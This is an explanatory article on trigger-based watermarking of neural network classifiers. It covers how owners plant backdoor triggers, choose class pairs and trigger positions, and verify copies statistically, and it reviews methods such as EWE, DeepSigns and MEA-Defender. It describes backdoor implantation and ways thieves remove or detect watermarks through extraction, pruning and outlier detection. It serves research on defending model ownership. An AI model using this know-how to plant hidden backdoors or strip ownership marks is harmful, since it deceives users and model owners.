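# Choosing Classes and Trigger Positions in Neural Network Watermarking

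## How trigger-based watermarks work and what the owner must choose

Neural network watermarking is a set of techniques for showing that someone copied a trained model. Training a good classifier takes data, computing time and expertise, but anyone who obtains a finished one can resell it or run a paid service on it with almost none of these. A watermark lets the owner recognise a copy later and make the case to a third party such as a court, though it does not prevent the copying.

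A common way to watermark a network is to plant a backdoor in it, a technique borrowed from attackers. The owner trains the network to give wrong outputs for a chosen set of inputs while working normally on everything else. The owner keeps these inputs secret and later tries them on any model that looks like a copy. A model trained independently is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. A neural network computes these probabilities in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights, then passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations form that layer's representation of the input. Training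 adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. The training algorithm uses the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Computing the gradient for an image's pixels instead of the weights shows where a small change to the image would affect the loss most.

### One watermark from start to finish

MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. To watermark a model trained to read these digits, the owner might take some images of the digit 3, paint a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the same corner of each, and change their labels from 3 to 5. The square is the trigger. The digit 3 is the source class and 5 is the target class, and together they form a class pair. The altered images with their new labels make up the trigger set. *Entangled Watermarks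 as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of corner square on MNIST.

The owner then trains the model on the ordinary images and the trigger set together. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) gives two conditions for success. The marked model must disagree with a model without the watermark on less than a small, fixed share of ordinary test images, and it must give the assigned label to nearly all trigger inputs. Large networks can meet both conditions because they have many more weights than their main task needs and can fit even arbitrary labels. Most 3s in the training data have no square and keep the label 3, so the square is the only consistent difference that training can use to separate 3s with the trigger from ordinary 3s.

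Some months later, a competitor opens a digit-reading service. The owner sends it new images of 3s with the square in the corner and measures the share it labels as 5, which is the watermark success rate. The false-positive rate is the same share for an unmarked model, one trained independently without the watermark. If the competitor's model answers 5 far more often than an unmarked model would, the owner has evidence of copying.

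The evidence is weak if the owner could have made it up afterwards. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) point out in *DAWN* that anyone with access to two models can easily search for inputs on which they disagree, then present the second model's answers as a "watermark". The usual remedy is a cryptographic commitment, which hides the trigger set until the owner reveals it and prevents the owner from changing it. The owner publishes the commitment with a time stamp before any dispute. In the procedure of Szyller and colleagues, a trusted judge checks the date and then queries the suspect model.

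To check for a trigger-based watermark, the owner needs only the suspect model's predictions, and the predicted class is enough. Other watermarks are stored in the weights themselves. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes an early scheme that adds a term to the training loss so that certain weights encode a secret string of bits. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the string back. The main practical argument for triggers is that a thief who runs the copy behind a web service does not reveal those weights.

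### The designs of 2018

Two groups published trigger-based designs in 2018, and researchers still test new schemes against both. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images that belonged to no class and assigned each a random label, such as "automobile". They added two of these images to every batch of ordinary training images, both when training models from scratch and when further training finished models. In both cases, the marked model gave all 100 images their assigned labels.

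The watermark barely affected accuracy on the main task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 93.42% without the watermark, 93.81% with a watermark trained in from scratch and 93.65% with one added after training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the corresponding figures were 74.01%, 73.67% and 73.62%. An unmarked model matched 7 of the 100 random labels on CIFAR-10 and 1 on CIFAR-100, roughly what guessing would produce. Choosing the images at random also helps in a legal dispute, because they are unrelated and an opponent who sees a few learns nothing about the rest.

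Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, tried three kinds of trigger set. In the first, as *ChainMarks* (2025) describes it, the owner adds a fixed mark, such as a white square over one region or a company's name, to images from a single class. The second replaces the mark with a fixed pattern of random noise. The third uses whole images from an unrelated domain, much as Adi and colleagues did. Accuracy stayed close to the clean model's with all three. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) lists 99.28% for a clean MNIST model and 99.41% to 99.46% for the marked ones. For CIFAR-10, it lists 78.6% for the clean model and 78.12% to 78.49% for the marked ones.

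The designs differ more in what the model learns. With a logo or a noise pattern, all trigger images are labelled with one target class, and the model learns to assign that class to new images containing the pattern. Abstract images have no common pattern, so the model has to memorise them one by one. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the owner therefore has to check an abstract-image watermark with the same images used in training. A set of 100 abstract images provides only 100 useful queries, but an owner with a logo can make more by adding it to ordinary images.

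### Three choices, four demands

An owner who uses a logo or a square as the trigger must choose which class the images come from, which class the model should assign them to, and where the mark goes. An owner who uses abstract images mostly avoids these choices. In the toy example, ten digits give 90 ordered class pairs, and a 3-by-3 square fits into a 28-by-28 image in 676 places, which makes 60,840 possible watermarks even if the square's size and colour are fixed. The source class can also come from outside the main task. Jia and colleagues also marked a clothing classifier with images of handwritten digits. Training a model for each option would take too much computation, so owners look for signals that need less, and activations and gradients are the obvious candidates.

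Boenisch lists eight requirements for a good watermark, and *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) lists six. Four of these requirements directly affect the choice of classes and trigger positions.

The marked model has to stay accurate on its main task. The trigger set can reduce that accuracy by blurring a boundary between classes that the task depends on. For instance, if the square is too faint, training the model to classify a 3 with a square as a 5 can also make it more likely to classify some plain 3s as 5s.

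The watermark test should rarely flag unmarked models. If the secret label is 5 and the trigger happens to make a 3 look like a 5, any accurate digit classifier would give the secret label, and the owner would accuse innocent people.

The watermark has to survive common removal attempts, including fine-tuning, pruning and model extraction. In fine-tuning, the attacker trains the copied model further, usually on ordinary data, so that its weights move away from the values that produced the secret answer. In pruning, the attacker deletes weights or neurons that contribute little to ordinary predictions, hoping that the watermark depends on them. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model, records its answers and uses them to train a new model, called the stolen model, without touching the original weights. The recorded answers can be soft labels, which give the probabilities of all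 classes, or hard labels, which give only the top class.

Finally, the watermark has to resist detection. A thief who can tell that a model is marked, or work out its target class, knows what to remove. A thief who can recognise the trigger inputs as they arrive can answer those queries at random without changing the model.

These demands conflict. Boenisch gives the extreme example of a check that declares every model stolen, which catches every thief but also accuses everyone else. A less obvious conflict is between keeping the model accurate and having the watermark survive in extracted copies. A model can easily learn a trigger set that looks nothing like the ordinary data without disturbing its main task, but Jia and colleagues argue that this difference is why extracted copies lose such watermarks.

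### How many hits prove a copy

A single hit proves very little because unmarked models make mistakes too, so the owner needs enough queries to tell a marked model from an unmarked one. Suppose there are ten classes and an unmarked model gives the target label to 10% of trigger inputs. In 50 queries it will average 5 hits, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 2.1$. A stolen model with a 40% success rate will average 20 hits, about seven standard deviations higher.

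The exact version of this test uses the binomial distribution. If an unmarked model matches each label independently with probability $p_0$, then the chance that it scores at least $M$ hits in $K$ queries is

$$p = \sum_{j=M}^{K} \binom{K}{j} p_0^{\,j} (1-p_0)^{K-j}.$$

The owner fixes an acceptable risk of false accusation in advance and claims that a model is a copy only if $p$ falls below it. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) calculated that, with 50 queries and ten classes, the owner needs 11 hits for a risk under 1% and 14 for a risk under 0.1%. An unmarked model would score 20 hits about twice in a hundred million tries. A stolen model with 40% success would miss the 11-hit threshold about once in 450 tries and the 14-hit threshold about 3% of the time. Poursiami and colleagues work mainly with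 classifiers that store each class as one long vector, but the arithmetic is the same for any model. They also ran 36,000 checks per dataset with trigger sets that did not belong to the model. On MNIST, 0.925% of these passed at the 11-hit threshold, compared with the 0.935% predicted by the formula.

With more classes, chance matches are rarer, so the owner needs fewer hits. At the 1% level, 7 hits in 50 suffice with 26 classes, compared with 16 for six classes. Szyller and colleagues calculate that with 256 classes and 70 trigger inputs, an owner could tolerate wrong answers on 80% of the inputs, and an innocent model would still have less than a $2^{-64}$ chance of passing.

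The number of queries the owner needs depends mostly on how much of the watermark remains in the copy, and it climbs steeply as the watermark's success rate approaches the false-positive rate. Jia and colleagues set the false-positive rate at chance and require 95% confidence. They find that 30 queries are enough when the success rate is above 23%, and 30 is the smallest number for which they trust the normal approximation behind their test. At 18.74%, the lowest rate their method left in an extracted copy (on CIFAR-10), the owner needs just under 100. They had already subtracted the unmarked model's rate from that 18.74%, so the raw rate was at least as high and the owner may need fewer queries.

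Confidence of 95% still means accusing one innocent model in twenty, though, which is a lot for a court. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, want at most one false accusation in 10,000 and one missed copy in 100. They use the formula

$$N = \frac{2\,(Z_{\alpha/2} + Z_{\beta})^2}{d^2},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those two error rates, the $Z$ values are the matching cut-offs of the normal distribution, and $d$ is the success rate. A rate of 10% then calls for 7,730 queries, and the 18.74% of Jia and colleagues would call for about 2,200. This is probably too pessimistic. The formula expects a difference measured in standard deviations, and a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so putting in the raw rate inflates the count at least fourfold. Even after that correction the owner would need several hundred queries, and the operator of a suspect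 service might well notice them.

These numbers are correct only if the owner knows the false-positive rate. Szyller and colleagues set it to $1/C$ for $C$ classes "for simplicity". Poursiami and colleagues can justify the same rate for randomly labelled trigger sets, because the owner draws each label without looking at any model. An unmarked model therefore matches each label with probability $1/C$, even if it puts every unusual image into the same class. This reasoning fails when the whole trigger set has one target class. If unmarked models tend to classify a 3 with a square on it as a 5, that tendency affects every query. If the true rate is 20% but the owner believes it is 10%, an unmarked model reaches the 11-hit threshold 42% of the time, although the test was meant to flag fewer than 1% of unmarked models. An owner with a single target class therefore has to measure the rate on unmarked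 models, separately for each class pair and trigger position under consideration.

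## Shared activations between the watermark and the main task

A thief who copies a model's weights also copies the whole watermark, but Boenisch points out that a model made by extraction may lack part of it even if the thief doesn't try to remove it. Poursiami and colleagues tested this with trigger inputs that look nothing like the main task's data. They extracted copies on four datasets, using ordinary inputs and hard labels. The copies agreed closely with the originals on ordinary inputs, but in every case they matched the trigger labels no more often than chance.

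### A watermark that disappears in copying

Jia and colleagues show the reason with a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Its main task is to output 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and 0 otherwise. The watermark is a secret rule that the model should output 1 when $x_2 = -1$, whatever $x_1$ is. Ordinary inputs never have a negative $x_2$, so the rule does not interfere with the task.

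The marked model is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 2 - 1\big).$$

Here $R(z) = \max(0, z)$, so each $R$ term is a neuron that outputs zero when its total is negative. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into a probability. The model predicts 1 when that probability is above 0.5, which happens when the sum is positive.

For ordinary inputs, all three neurons pass on their totals unchanged, and the sum is $x_1 + 2x_2 - (x_2 + 2) + 1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is the correct rule for the task. At $x_2 = -1$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the third outputs 1, so the sum is $x_1 + 0 - 1 + 1 = x_1$. Any $x_1$ between 0 and 1 then gives a probability between 0.5 and 0.73, so the model predicts 1, as the owner intended.

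The thief queries this model with ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same shape on the answers. Jia and colleagues obtained the copy

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(0.96R(x_1) + 0.54R(x_2) + 0.54R(x_2) - 1\big).$$

On ordinary inputs the sum is $0.96x_1 + 1.08x_2 - 1$, and the copy's output differs from the original's on only about 3% of them. At $x_2 = -1$, both neurons that read $x_2$ output 0, so the sum is $0.96x_1 - 1$. Even at $x_1 = 1$ this is only $-0.04$, which gives a probability of 0.49, so the copy classifies the input as 0 and the watermark is lost.

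The thief needed no special technique to lose the watermark. On ordinary inputs, the marked model computes exactly $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, as an unmarked model could, so its answers contain no information about the secret rule, even as soft labels. This happened even though the watermark shares the third neuron with the main task, whose answers would be wrong without that neuron. The watermark would have survived only if the answer to some ordinary query had depended on the secret rule.

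### Different neurons for the square

In a larger classifier nobody can work out the rule from the weights, so Jia and colleagues looked at which neurons respond. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST, watermarked it with their corner square, and counted how often each neuron was active for ordinary digits and for digits with the square. The two kinds of input activated different neurons, and the digits with the square activated fewer, probably because a square is easier to recognize than a digit. A larger network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, gave the same result.

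Jia and colleagues conclude that ordinary training roughly splits the network into one part for the task and another for the watermark. Ordinary queries make little use of the watermark part, so a copy has little chance to learn it. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a network with four convolutional layers, using a different trigger set, the abstract images of Adi and colleagues. Both groups show the split in heat maps that the reader has to judge by eye, so the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence of its size.

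### Measuring how far two groups mix

To prevent the split, the owner needs a measure of mixing that training can increase. Jia and colleagues adapted one from Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, who studied how classes mix inside a network. Take a batch of $b$ points, each belonging to a group $y_i$. For each point, pick one of the others at random, with nearer points more likely. The soft nearest neighbour loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the pick comes from the same group, averaged over the batch:

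$$\mathrm{SNNL}(x, y, T) = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/T}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/T}}.$$

Each $x_i$ can be a raw input or a hidden layer's representation of it. The temperature $T$ controls how quickly the chance of picking a point falls with distance. If the groups form separate clusters, nearly every pick comes from the same group and the loss is close to zero. The loss rises as the groups mix, so a high value means high entanglement, which is the overlap between the representations of watermark inputs and ordinary inputs.

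Suppose each representation is a single number and $T = 1$. Two watermark inputs are at 0 and 1, and two ordinary inputs of the target class are at 3 and 4. From the watermark point at 1, the other watermark point has weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, while the target points have weights $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ and $e^{-9} \approx 0.0001$. The chance of picking a point from the same group is $0.368/0.386 \approx 0.95$, which contributes 0.049 to the sum. The watermark point at 0 is farther from the target points and contributes only 0.0003. The target points contribute the same two amounts by symmetry, so the average is about 0.02.

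The watermark points are now at 0 and 2, and the target points are at 1 and 3. For the watermark point at 2, the other watermark point has weight 0.018, but each target point is one unit away and has weight 0.368. The chance of picking the same group falls to $0.018/0.754 \approx 0.024$, which contributes 3.7. The point at 0 contributes 3.0, and the average over all four points is about 3.4.

These values depend on the temperature. At a very high $T$, each point picks almost evenly among the other three regardless of distance, so both arrangements score about $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Frosst and colleagues avoid an arbitrary choice by using the temperature that gives the lowest loss, which they approximate by gradient descent on $T$. Under this rule, the separated points score almost 0 and the interleaved points about 1.1.

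### Training with entanglement

Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), Jia and colleagues' method, uses this loss to give watermark inputs and ordinary inputs of the target class similar representations. If the owner wants the model to classify a 3 with a square as a 5, the hidden layers should also produce similar activations for that image and for an ordinary 5.

The owner picks the source and target classes and puts the trigger where the gradient of the entanglement loss is largest. The owner can then adjust the pixels of the trigger inputs in small steps. Most steps lower a clean model's confidence in the target class, which guards against false positives. The rest raise the entanglement loss, so less entangling is left for later training.

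The total training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(X, Y) - \kappa \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w^{(l)}, X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\, Y',\, T^{(l)}\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy classification loss. In the second term, $X_w^{(l)}$ and $X_{c_T}^{(l)}$ are layer $l$'s representations of the watermark inputs and of ordinary inputs from the target class $c_T$. The labels $Y'$ only record which of these two groups each input belongs to. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much entanglement counts relative to classification. The owner has to subtract the entanglement term because training lowers the total loss and SNNL rises as the groups mix, so adding the term would push them apart.

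The owner alternates between training on $r$ batches of ordinary data with $\kappa = 0$, which train only the main task, and one batch with $\kappa > 0$ that combines watermark inputs with ordinary images of the target class, all given the target label. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing, model extraction could remove the watermark when $r$ was above 3, while accuracy dropped significantly when $r$ was below 1. The extra batches mean training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

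Choosing the weight $\kappa$ involves a similar compromise. Jia and colleagues found that values around 10 kept accuracy close to an unmarked model's but gave a watermark success of about 40%. Larger values raised success to close to 100% but reduced accuracy significantly.

The formula sums over all layers, but the experiments used only some of them. In the convolutional networks, Jia and colleagues computed the entanglement term after both convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer. In the residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, they used the last three of eight blocks. Their activation maps suggest that the last layers alone would be enough, and accuracy was slightly higher when they left some layers out. Each layer has its own temperature, which training adjusts by gradient steps along with the weights, and the starting temperature made little difference.

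### Evidence that the representations overlap

Jia and colleagues checked how EWE affected the representations. In the 32-neuron network, digits with the square now activated much the same neurons as ordinary digits. In the convolutional network, the similarity increased from layer to layer.

They also projected the last hidden layer's representations onto the two directions in which the data varied most. With ordinary training, the watermark inputs formed a separate cluster from the real 7s, the target class, although the model gave both the same label. With EWE, the two clusters overlapped. The third check was kernel alignment, which measures how similar two sets of representations are after centring each set. It rose as $\kappa$ increased from zero.

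These results confirm that the extra term works as intended, which is not very surprising because training optimised it directly. They do not show complete overlap, since clusters that coincide in two dimensions can still be separate in others. In copies of EWE models trained on Fashion MNIST, two standard outlier detectors each identified more than 90% of the watermark inputs using the last hidden layer's activations, though they also flagged some ordinary images.

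### Where mixing is difficult and what it costs

Residual networks have difficulty using the same activations for watermarked and ordinary images. A digit 1 with a square shares almost no features with an ordinary 9, and Jia and colleagues think the direct connections around each block make it harder for the network to find shared features. Raising $\kappa$ to force the overlap can make the model misclassify ordinary images of both the source and the target class. Residual networks could not entangle triggers placed on the task's own images, although comparable deep convolutional networks without these connections could. Jia and colleagues therefore took the source images for residual networks from another dataset, because entangling those images reduced accuracy less.

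As the number of classes grew on CIFAR-100, models watermarked with either EWE or the ordinary method also became significantly less accurate than an unmarked model. Jia and colleagues suspect that having more clusters in the representation makes it harder to bring two arbitrary clusters together.

The reported accuracy loss from EWE is 0.81 percentage points on average and about 3 at most. The average covers six combinations of dataset and network, and a single residual network accounts for two thirds of the total loss. The other five average 0.31 points. The baseline models already carry an ordinary watermark, so these figures leave out any loss that both methods cause.

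Three later groups compared EWE with unmarked models instead: Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Class-feature Watermark*, 2025), Mei, Zhang and colleagues (*T2S*, 2026), and Yang and colleagues. In the table, "accuracy without EWE" is the accuracy of a model with an ordinary watermark in the rows from Jia and colleagues, and of an unmarked model in the other rows. Speech Commands is a set of recordings of ten spoken words.

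| Measured by | Dataset and type of network | Accuracy without EWE | Accuracy with EWE | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.12 |
| Jia and colleagues | Fashion MNIST, convolutional | 90.48% | 90.31% | 0.17 |
| Jia and colleagues | Speech Commands, recurrent | 98.11% | 97.50% | 0.61 |
| Jia and colleagues | Fashion MNIST, residual | 91.64% | 88.33% | 3.31 |
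| Jia and colleagues | CIFAR-10, residual | 85.82% | 85.41% | 0.41 |
| Jia and colleagues | CIFAR-100, residual | 54.11% | 53.85% | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, residual | 93.55% | 91.98% | 1.57 |
| Mei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, residual | 90.05% | 89.15% | 0.90 |
| Mei and colleagues | CIFAR-100, residual | 70.28% | 70.12% | 0.16 |
| Yang and colleagues | Fashion MNIST, convolutional | 91.50% | 86.33% | 5.17 |

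On Fashion MNIST, Yang and colleagues found a drop in accuracy thirty times that in the original experiments, although both groups used networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Different choices of $\kappa$ and $r$ could explain this gap, because both settings trade accuracy for watermark success. An owner should probably treat a drop of 0.81 points as achievable with careful tuning and measure the drop again for each new model.

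Mixing representations does not have to reduce accuracy. When Frosst and colleagues used the same loss to mix all the classes in the hidden layers, average accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion MNIST. They left the output layer free to separate the classes. EWE's requirement is more awkward because the network has to represent a 3 with a square like a 5 while keeping plain 3s and 5s apart.

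### Does overlap cause survival?

Copies of EWE models keep far more of the watermark than copies of models with an ordinary watermark. The added loss term evidently helps, but it could work by changing something other than overlap, such as how tightly the watermark inputs cluster.

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure overlap separately. At each layer, they averaged the representations of the watermark inputs, did the same for the ordinary inputs, and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. This similarity is 1 when the averages point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The overlap score is the lowest similarity at any layer.

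They support the score with a proof for linear models. The output of a linear copy is a weighted sum of the answers it was trained on. If the watermark output has no overlap with those answers, meaning it is perpendicular to all of them, no weighting can produce it and the copy loses the watermark. The proof does not show that more overlap improves survival, and it does not cover deep networks, which are not linear.

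Xiao and colleagues then compared seven watermarking and backdoor methods and found that copies generally kept more of the watermark when the overlap score was higher. Watermark success in the copy dropped sharply below a score of about 0.3. This is only a correlation, because the methods also differ in their triggers, their training and the amount of marked data.

Their own watermark, which gives one shared label to images from several classes outside the main task, allows a more controlled comparison. They embedded it in CIFAR-10 models using different extra loss terms, then extracted a copy of each model. One term directly raises the cosine similarity. Another, the compactness term, keeps the representations of watermark inputs close together along the directions in which extraction tends to distort them.

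| Extra loss term | Overlap score | Accuracy of marked model | Watermark success in copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.70% | 57.33% |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.13% | 73.33% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 93.31% | 92.00% |
| Compactness | 0.04 | 93.40% | 68.67% |
| Cosine similarity and compactness | 0.75 | 93.26% | 91.33% |

The rise from 57% to 92% with the cosine term is the best evidence that overlap helps the watermark survive, since the watermark and the main task stayed the same. But overlap cannot be the only cause. The compactness term reduced the overlap score to almost zero, yet the copy kept more of the watermark than with no extra term. The model with both terms had less overlap than the one with the soft nearest neighbour loss, but its copy's success rate was 18 points higher. The sharp drop below 0.3 does not appear here either.

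The two-input network is another counterexample. Its average hidden-layer activations for ordinary and watermark inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.95, yet extraction removes the watermark completely. Averaging can hide the one difference that matters, which here is the sign of $x_2$.

Mei and colleagues improved the watermark's survival without any overlap term. In their method, the owner extracts a simulated copy during training, tests it on the trigger set, and adjusts the original model so that the watermark transfers better. Mei and colleagues compared models trained with and without this step on CIFAR-10, using the same kinds of trigger and soft-label extraction. The watermark's success rate in the copy rose from 3.73% to 99.87% for a learned pattern added to images of one class, from 31.30% to 99.73% for blends of images from two classes, and from 52.33% to 94.47% for out-of-distribution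 images. The simulated extraction may also increase overlap, which they did not measure.

The 52.33% is also hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary queries never reach an out-of-distribution watermark. Poursiami and colleagues got chance-level results, but they used hard labels and random trigger labels, while Mei and colleagues used soft labels and one target class. Either difference might explain why the results differ. The evidence so far suggests that increasing overlap is one effective way to make a watermark survive extraction, but an owner cannot predict survival from the overlap score alone.

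### Writing the message into the activations

EWE changes the activations so that a copy's predictions will reveal the watermark. *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) stores the watermark in the activations themselves. The owner chooses one or more classes and a string of bits, then trains the network so that the centres of those classes in a hidden layer encode the string. A class centre is the average of the layer's activations over one class.

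The owner also draws a secret random matrix $A$. If $\mu$ is a class centre, the owner reads the message by computing

$$G = \sigma(\mu A), \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G_j > 0.5, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, a class centre is at $(1, 2)$ and a column of $A$ is $(0.5, -0.8)$. Their product is $0.5 - 1.6 = -1.1$, and $\sigma(-1.1)$ is about 0.25, so the bit is 0. To store a 1, training could move the centre to $(2, 1)$, which raises the product to 0.2 and the output of $\sigma$ to about 0.55. *DICTION* (2022) describes this reading step as a single-layer network with a sigmoid output.

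The training loss has a term that fits the bits and another that pulls each input's activations towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres. The second term reduces entanglement between classes, whereas EWE increases the entanglement of watermark inputs with one class. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* explains that keeping the classes far apart helps the network classify correctly.

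To check a suspect model, the owner runs about 1% of the training data through it, restricted to the chosen classes, averages the activations and counts the wrong bits. Watermarking changed accuracy only slightly. With a 4-bit message, an MNIST model went from 98.54% to 98.13%, and with 128 bits, a residual network on CIFAR-10 went from 91.42% to 92.02%. All the bits remained correct after 200 further passes through the training data. The message also survived when up to 90% of the weights were deleted on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10. However, four bits are weak evidence because random guessing would reproduce them once in 16 tries.

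The owner needs access to the suspect model's activations, which a web service does not normally provide. Rouhani and colleagues tested pruning, fine-tuning and attempts to overwrite the message, but not model extraction. A copy trained from scratch need not represent the same feature in the same neuron, so its class centres would probably give random bits even if its predictions were almost identical to the original's.

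DeepSigns has a second watermark for suspect models behind a web service, which can be checked using only their predictions. The owner generates random images whose activations fall in regions that the training data rarely reaches, gives them random labels and fine-tunes the model on them. The owner starts with 20 times as many images as needed and keeps only those to which the marked model gives the assigned label and the original model does not. Rouhani and colleagues argue that these regions differ from model to model, which keeps false positives low. A thief's ordinary queries during extraction are also least likely to reach these regions.

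## Choosing the source classes

The source classes determine how closely the trigger inputs resemble a thief's queries, which are mostly ordinary images. An owner can take the inputs from one class of the main task or from another dataset, blend images from two task classes, or tile images from four.

### One class of the task

In the digit example, the thief's queries will include many 3s but none with the white square, and the marked model will correctly classify nearly all of them as 3s. From these answers, the copy learns to recognise the source class but not the secret rule. This probably works against the watermark, because a copy that recognises a 3 and ignores the square will answer 3 instead of 5. When Mei and colleagues used ordinary training with a learned pattern on one CIFAR-10 class, the copy gave the secret label less often than random guessing would.

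Xiao and colleagues point out another weakness of triggers made by altering ordinary images. The trigger has a different label from the original image, so the model's decision boundary, where its prediction changes from one class to another, has to pass between the two. An attacker who has the copy's weights can disturb the boundaries around ordinary images without knowing what the trigger looks like. Blends of task images have the same weakness.

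### Images from another dataset

Xiao and colleagues take their trigger inputs from classes outside the task so that there is no boundary between plain and altered images for an attacker to disturb. For example, if the owner of a clothing classifier uses handwritten digits as trigger inputs, the clothing data contain no plain digits with other labels. But because these classes are varied, extraction distorts their images' representations by different amounts and can scatter them. The compactness term that Xiao and colleagues use is meant to prevent this.

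In experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues, copies gave the secret label to more than half of the outside images, even without an extra loss term or simulated extraction. Ordinary queries should reveal very little about such a watermark, but most photographs share edges and textures, so a copy may learn something from those queries about images of quite different subjects.

Images from outside the task can cause false positives if they resemble one of the task's classes. Yang and colleagues gave a single target label to images unrelated to the task, and an unmarked CIFAR-10 model gave the same label to 18.56% of them. The rate was about 1% on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-100.

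### A blend of two classes

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes trigger inputs by combining images from two task classes. On CIFAR-10, for example, it pastes part of an automobile image over the right half of an airplane image and labels the result as a bird. The combined image contains only features of the main task, but a user is unlikely to send it. Plain task images with wrong labels would be closest to a thief's queries, but the paper rejects them because ordinary users would then get wrong answers for similar images.

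They tried four ways of combining the images. Cropping and pasting, as in the example, is the default. Pixel merging averages the two images pixel by pixel. Stripe combination divides both images into five columns and takes three from the airplane and two from the automobile. The last method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. It averages the compressed versions of both images and reconstructs a single image from the average.

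In extracted copies, the watermark success rate was 76.20% with pasting, 77.72% with merging, 72.00% with stripes and 60.74% with the autoencoder. Lv and colleagues think the autoencoder adds noise unrelated to the main task, so ordinary queries transfer that watermark less well.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{utility} + \alpha_2 L_{wm} + \alpha_3 L_{eva}.$$

The utility loss is the usual loss on ordinary images. The watermark loss has two terms of its own, $L_{wm} = \beta_1 L_{com} + \beta_2 L_{ver}$. The verification loss $L_{ver}$ trains the model to give blends the target label. The combination loss $L_{com}$ keeps the output for a blend $x_{wm}$ close to the outputs for ordinary images $x_i$ and $x_j$ of the two source classes:

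$$L_{com} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_{wm}), f(x_i)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_{wm}), f(x_j)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for $x$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are equal.

These two terms conflict, because one pushes the output towards "bird" and the other towards "airplane" and "automobile". An output of 40% bird, 30% airplane and 30% automobile would be a compromise, with bird as the top class but most of the probability on the source classes. Lv and colleagues found that fixed weights did not balance the losses well, so during training they calculate positive weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the losses' gradients as small as possible.

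When the marked model was trained with the verification loss but not the combination loss, it gave the target label to 80.80% of the blends, while the copy did so for only 26.95%. With both losses, the rates were 100% and 76.20%. Part of the copy's gain came from the marked model learning the watermark better, but the share that survived copying also rose from a third to three quarters. Blending task images is evidently not enough by itself to make the watermark survive. In the tests by Mei and colleagues with ordinary training, two-class blends even survived less well than outside images.

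### Why other blends keep their true labels

The evasion loss $L_{eva}$ helps keep the source classes secret. A model that learns to classify one kind of airplane–automobile blend as a bird tends to do the same with other kinds. Without the evasion loss, the marked model classified 51.68% of these other combinations as birds. A thief could discover the source and target classes by blending images from every pair of classes and noticing that the model often assigned one pair's blends to the same unrelated class.

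Lv and colleagues therefore add training images that combine the same two classes in other ways, and label each one as an airplane or an automobile. This trains the model to give the secret label only to images combined in the owner's way. The share of other blends that the model classified as birds fell to 5.32%, and the share that the copy classified as birds fell from 48.10% to 5.26%. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed, and the watermark success rate stayed at 100%.

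### What ordinary queries reveal about a blend

Lv and colleagues argue that the watermark survives because the thief's queries include real birds. The marked model represents blends and real birds similarly, so a copy that learns to recognise birds should classify the blends as birds too. This assumes that the copy also represents blends and birds similarly, although it may never have been trained on a blend. In their plots, an unmarked model places the blends between airplanes and automobiles, and a copy could easily do the same.

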